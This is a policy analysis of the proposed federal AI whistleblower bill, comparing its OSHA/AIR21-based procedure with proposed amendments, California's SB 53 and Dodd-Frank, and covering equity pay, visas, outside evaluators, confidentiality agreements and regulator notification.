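John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, complained to OSHA under AIR21 in January 2017, alleging that the company had retaliated against him for raising safety problems. OSHA ruled against him, and he took the case to an administrative law judge. In March 2024, more than seven years after his complaint, he was in Charleston giving testimony to the lawyers ahead of the hearing when he died by suicide. No judge had yet heard the case. AIR21 has no kick-out, so he could not have moved the claim to federal court. Under the AI bill he could have done so after six months, although Murray's experience suggests that going to court does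 not guarantee a quick resolution.

### The proposed Office of Civil Rights

The administration's proposed Office of Civil Rights would take over every whistleblower law that OSHA enforces except Section 11(c). It would presumably handle the AI bill too. OSHA argues that the laws it would give up, which bring in about 30 percent of its complaints, have slowed its work on safety cases.

The new office would have 110 employees and $35 million. It would also enforce rules protecting disabled workers and veterans at federal contractors, and handle discrimination complaints from the department's own staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026). Richard Miller, a former Democratic congressional aide, told Bloomberg Law that the transferred cases "are going to rot" in a smaller office. Conn Maciel Carey says nobody has explained which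 office would investigate a worker's complaint under both Section 11(c) and another law.

OSHA would transfer a third of its whistleblower staff along with those 30 percent of complaints. Basing the headcount on the number of complaints would probably leave the new office short-staffed, because Sarbanes-Oxley cases can take much longer than safety cases. If the transferred cases needed even twice as much work as safety cases on average, they would make up about 46 percent of the workload. This is a rough guess, since the officials' estimate covered only Sarbanes-Oxley cases, and trucking cases may well be simpler.

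On June 9, 2026, the House Appropriations Committee approved $576.9 million for OSHA, slightly less than the administration had requested, according to Safety+Health's *House Appropriations Committee approves bill that would cut safety agency budgets*. Two days later, it sent the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 9260* (2026), to the full House. As of June 2026, the Senate committee had not yet published its own version. Labor lawyers told Bloomberg Law that the statutes let the Secretary assign these investigations to another office, so the department may not need to wait for Congress.

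### Does the protection get people to speak up?

A law under which complainants rarely win could still be worthwhile if it made employers more careful or employees more willing to report. The evidence that Moberly collected in 2012 is mixed. In one regular survey of private-sector employees, the share of those who had seen misconduct and said they reported it was 64 percent in 2003, 53 percent in 2005 and 65 percent in 2011. A separate study of corporate frauds between 1996 and 2004 found that employees exposed a smaller share of them after Sarbanes-Oxley. One explanation offered in the study is that keeping one's job is a small reward when colleagues may shun the whistleblower, and no reward if the fraud bankrupts the company.

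An experiment with financial professionals gave a more hopeful result. Those who learned about the Sarbanes-Oxley protections were far more likely to say they would report accounting fraud, even when the scenario made retaliation likely. But they risked nothing by saying so in an experiment, and they might have answered differently if the researchers had also told them how rarely OSHA finds for the worker.

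## Would the process protect someone who works on advanced AI?

Congress designed AIR21's procedure for airline workers, who mostly earn wages and whose industry has an established safety regulator. An AI engineer may earn as much in shares as in salary, and Congress has not yet created an equivalent regulator for AI. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (2026) proposes a dozen amendments to fit the AI bill to the industry. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues wrote it for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that helps AI insiders raise concerns, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. They want Congress to pass the bill, ideally with their changes.

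### Equity and visas

Engineers at Anthropic report median pay of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity, according to Gitau and colleagues. The AI bill offers double back pay but does not mention equity. A court might treat lost shares as back pay, which the bill doubles, or as compensatory damages, which it does not. It might also find their value too speculative to compensate.

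Suppose a company fires an engineer who earns $560,000 a year, half of it in shares, and she finds an equivalent job six months later. She has lost $140,000 in salary and $140,000 in shares. With back pay doubled, the company would owe her, before interest, $560,000 if the shares count as back pay, $420,000 if they count as ordinary damages and $280,000 if they count as neither. Her real loss could be much larger if the share price had risen fivefold since she joined, because she would also forfeit her unvested shares at the higher price and a new employer might not replace them.

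There is little case law on whether back pay includes equity. In *Shah v. Skillz*, a California court held that stock options are not "wages", but it was interpreting state labor law, so a federal court could still count equity as back pay under the AI bill. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably does cover equity, but they would add "equity or equity-like compensation" to the back pay clause to settle the matter.

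Employees of private companies often can sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so a company could also punish a former employee by excluding her from the sale. The bill's ban on discrimination in "post-employment" terms probably covers this, but Sayidali and colleagues want a sentence that expressly defines taking back equity as retaliation.

Getting the job back would solve more of these problems than money would, because the engineer's shares could start vesting again. To speed up reinstatement, Gitau and colleagues would borrow a California rule that lets the state's Labor Commissioner, after finding reasonable cause, ask a court for a temporary order. A federal version would give courts express power over preliminary reinstatement, which some judges have found they lack.

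Delay is even more damaging for a worker on an H-1B or similar visa, whose right to stay depends on an employer's sponsorship. Immigration rules have generally given such workers up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. OSHA's investigations have taken much longer on average, so a worker might win a reinstatement order after leaving the country.

Under the proposed amendment, withdrawing a worker's visa sponsorship because she made a report would count as retaliation. If she made a credible showing, the Department of Homeland Security would have to let her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint was pending. This could tempt people to file weak complaints to gain time, though they would need supporting documents. The amendment follows the POWER Act, which is also only a proposal, so nobody knows how well it would work. Because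 the bill uses "complaint" for a Labor Department case and "action" for a lawsuit, a worker who used the kick-out to move her case to court might lose the right to renew.

### Testers whom the developer does not pay

AI companies rely on outsiders for much of their safety testing. Some work for evaluation organizations that test models before release in unpaid partnerships with the developer. An evaluator might discover that the developer published only the favorable results or misled a regulator.

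The AI bill defines an employer as someone who pays a worker for work. If the evaluator's own organization fired her for reporting the developer, she could bring a claim against the organization. If the developer instead cut off her access to its models or pressed her organization to remove her, Gitau and colleagues think she would have no claim against the developer. Her lawyer might argue that the developer is an "employer" because it pays its own staff, and that the bill forbids employers to retaliate even "indirectly" against "a covered individual". That argument seems plausible if the developer got her fired, but it is weaker if she only lost access to a model.

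Congress and the courts have dealt with similar gaps before. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a public company's contractors. Another law protects employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grantees. Gitau and colleagues would extend the AI bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement with the developer. Those people could sue in federal court if a Labor Department complaint did not suit their situation.

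Double back pay would not help an academic who tests models for free. She would need her access restored, which a court could order under the bill's clause on "any other appropriate remedy". Researchers who test a public product without an agreement would remain unprotected even under the amendment. Companies need to be able to exclude testers who break the rules, as Sayidali and colleagues accept. An investigator could check whether the company had excluded other testers for the same breach, much as one would compare the airline mechanic's punishment with her colleagues'.

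### Agreements that prevent a report

OSHA's process begins only after an employer has punished someone. If a confidentiality agreement keeps a worker from reporting a problem, there is no retaliation for OSHA to investigate. The AI bill makes waivers of the rights it grants unenforceable, but an engineer who doesn't know that may read her contract and stay silent. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the GAO found in March 2026 that sweeping agreements discourage reports for this reason.

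The proposed remedy is modeled on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted under Dodd-Frank. The rule forbids anyone from impeding reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. An agreement can violate the rule even if the company never enforces it and nobody stays silent because of it. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. The rule does not help an engineer whose warning is unrelated to securities.

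Gitau and colleagues would forbid AI employers from discouraging protected reports, including by "imposing, maintaining, enforcing, or threatening to enforce" an agreement that workers could reasonably read as restricting those reports. Because the ban covers "maintaining" an agreement, an engineer who signed her contract two years ago could argue that the violation was still going on and that the 90-day deadline had not passed.

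Copying the SEC's wording would not give the Labor Department the SEC's enforcement powers. The SEC can open a case itself and impose a fine, whereas the AIR21 procedure starts with a worker's complaint. A worker whose contract makes her afraid to report a danger may also be afraid to file a complaint about the contract. Gitau and colleagues separately propose letting the Secretary of Labor fine organizations up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which would be up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. They would also make deliberate retaliation a crime. The SEC's wording and the fines would work best together, but the department would need staff to look for unlawful agreements, and its whistleblower program has been shrinking.

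Telling workers about their rights would cost less. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 require developers to do this and to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the AI bill requires neither.

### What an investigator would have to decide

The AI bill's most disputed wording protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger". Courts have three decades of experience with the second phrase but none with the first. Gitau and colleagues object that a worker would have to establish both the danger and the poor response, and that an employer could point to almost any response as a defense.

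They somewhat overstate the burden. The worker needs only a reasonable belief, so she would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. She would still need grounds for two beliefs instead of one, and she may not know what other teams have done about the problem.

The wording could also fail to protect the most responsible kind of report. Suppose an engineer discovers a danger in the morning and tells her supervisor that afternoon. The company has not yet had a chance to respond, so it could argue that there was no failure for her to report. The wording is also mostly unnecessary for keeping everyday disagreements about risk out of court, because the phrase "substantial and specific" already excludes many of them. Bullock and Arnold expect that phrase to exclude highly speculative fears.

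Suppose the engineer reports that a new model could help a novice attack a power grid. The company replies that its filters block nearly all such requests and says it fired her for poor performance. The OSHA investigator would have to decide whether someone with her training and information could reasonably believe that the model was dangerous and that the filters were not good enough. The investigator would not have to decide whether the model was in fact dangerous.

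An investigator might be able to settle this from test results and colleagues' messages, without much technical knowledge. In a harder case, the investigator would have to judge competing interpretations of the tests without detailed official standards like those in aviation. OSHA's investigators have struggled with financial terminology, and AI evaluations are probably no easier. If the case reached a hearing, the judge could hear from experts, and a losing employer would have to pay the worker's expert witness fees.

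Gitau and colleagues also propose a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer shows otherwise. California has a similar rule. The presumption would help the engineer prove why the company fired her, but not that the law protected her report. Other amendments would extend protection to workers who report violations of state AI laws, help a colleague make a report or refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal.

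### Who hears about the danger

Even if the engineer wins her job back, the model may remain in use, because the Labor Department rules only on the retaliation. AIR21 partly makes up for this by requiring the Secretary of Labor to notify the FAA of each complaint (title 49, U.S. Code, 2001).

The bill that Grassley introduced in the U.S. Congress would instead direct the notice to "each person named in the complaint, including the employer". This sensibly leaves out the FAA but does not add an AI agency, so the company would learn of the complaint while the government's AI specialists might not. Sarbanes-Oxley's notice clause does not mention the SEC either, but OSHA's regulations provide for sending the SEC a copy. OSHA could make a similar rule for AI if it had a suitable agency to notify.

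The nearest candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. The Great American AI Act draft would write the center into law and authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 4, 2026) reports on three newer proposals that would create an AI regulator in the same department with power to block dangerous models. None of them is law. If one passes, Congress could add the new regulator to the AI bill's notice clause with a short amendment.

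The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, wants a government office or hotline dedicated to AI whistleblowers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* argues that workers would then have an obvious place to go and some assurance that their reports would reach people able to assess them. The office could also store sensitive information securely. LawAI suggested the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Department of Commerce, for this role. The federal railroad and trucking laws already require agencies to set up reporting processes.

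LawAI adds that lawmakers could protect danger reports only if they are made to this office, if companies were worried about their secrets. Workers would lose a lot under that limit, because the AI bill protects reports to Congress and to supervisors, and a single office might be slow or unwilling to act. An office that supplemented those channels would have few drawbacks apart from its cost. Workers would still need the retaliation process, because a hotline can't reinstate someone who has been fired.

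Gitau and colleagues would go further and protect workers who go public if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. They call direct disclosure to the public unprecedented in American law, although federal employees already have some protection when they talk to the press. LawAI raises a more serious objection, that details of a dangerous capability could help other people reproduce it. The amendment excludes classified information, but a company's test results may be dangerous without being classified.

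### Trade secrets and industry objections

AI companies have good reason to worry about a whistleblower law that protects every disclosure, because a competitor could hire away an engineer and claim that the law protected any information she brought with her. The AI bill avoids this problem by covering only reports to officials or within the company.

A worker who discloses trade secrets may still be exposed. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets to government officials in confidence, but "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". An engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law may fall outside that immunity. The AI bill protects only a "lawful act", so her employer could argue that disclosing the secret was unlawful and that the bill doesn't protect her either. A sentence extending the immunity to reports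 covered by the AI bill would prevent this.

Public industry opposition to the AI bill is hard to find. Bullock and Arnold noted in June 2025 that even Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the commentator Dean Ball, whom they describe as focused on innovation, had reacted favorably to bills such as SB 53. ArentFox Schiff reports that some in industry oppose the draft Great American AI Act, but does not link their opposition to the whistleblower section. Companies may also see little need to oppose a bill that has not advanced.

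### The case for keeping the Labor Department

AIR21's procedure has the advantage of being familiar. Judges and lawyers have worked with its burden of proof for more than two decades, and the Supreme Court's ruling for Trevor Murray should help AI workers as well. A new system would raise many more questions like the one about "failure to appropriately respond".

An engineer who has just lost her income can also take the first step, filing a complaint, without paying a lawyer. The company's written response to OSHA may help her later if the company changes its story, and she can still reach a jury through the kick-out.

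Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation* presents the National Whistleblower Center's case for the bill, which rests partly on equal treatment, since AI workers lack the clear protections that nuclear and aviation workers have. Senator Coons's office (2025) quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, who also supports the bill and says that employees have firsthand knowledge of dangerous practices. These are good arguments for protecting AI workers, but they don't show that the Labor Department is the best agency to do it.

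### Two other designs

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, is aimed at the largest AI developers. Gantt, a Harvard law student, explains on the OnLabor blog that it protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

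Under SB 53, a covered employee can report only violations of the law itself and dangers resulting from a "catastrophic risk". This is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several specified ways. Gantt gives the example of chatbots that contribute to users' psychotic episodes. An employee who reported this would probably have no protection under SB 53's danger clause but could rely on the AI bill. California's general whistleblower law fills part of the gap because it protects employees who report violations of any law, presumably including SB 53.

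Dodd-Frank's design would free AI workers from the 90-day deadline and the 180-day wait. But they would need a lawyer from the start, and they could lose AIR21's burden of proof unless Congress included it. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank protects only people who have reported to the SEC, so an AI version would need a clause to cover internal reports.

Congress could instead let workers choose between filing a complaint with the Labor Department and suing in federal court. Gitau and colleagues propose a direct lawsuit only for outsiders such as evaluators. Extending that option to employees would help those who can afford to sue, and the others could still file with OSHA, which investigates at no charge.
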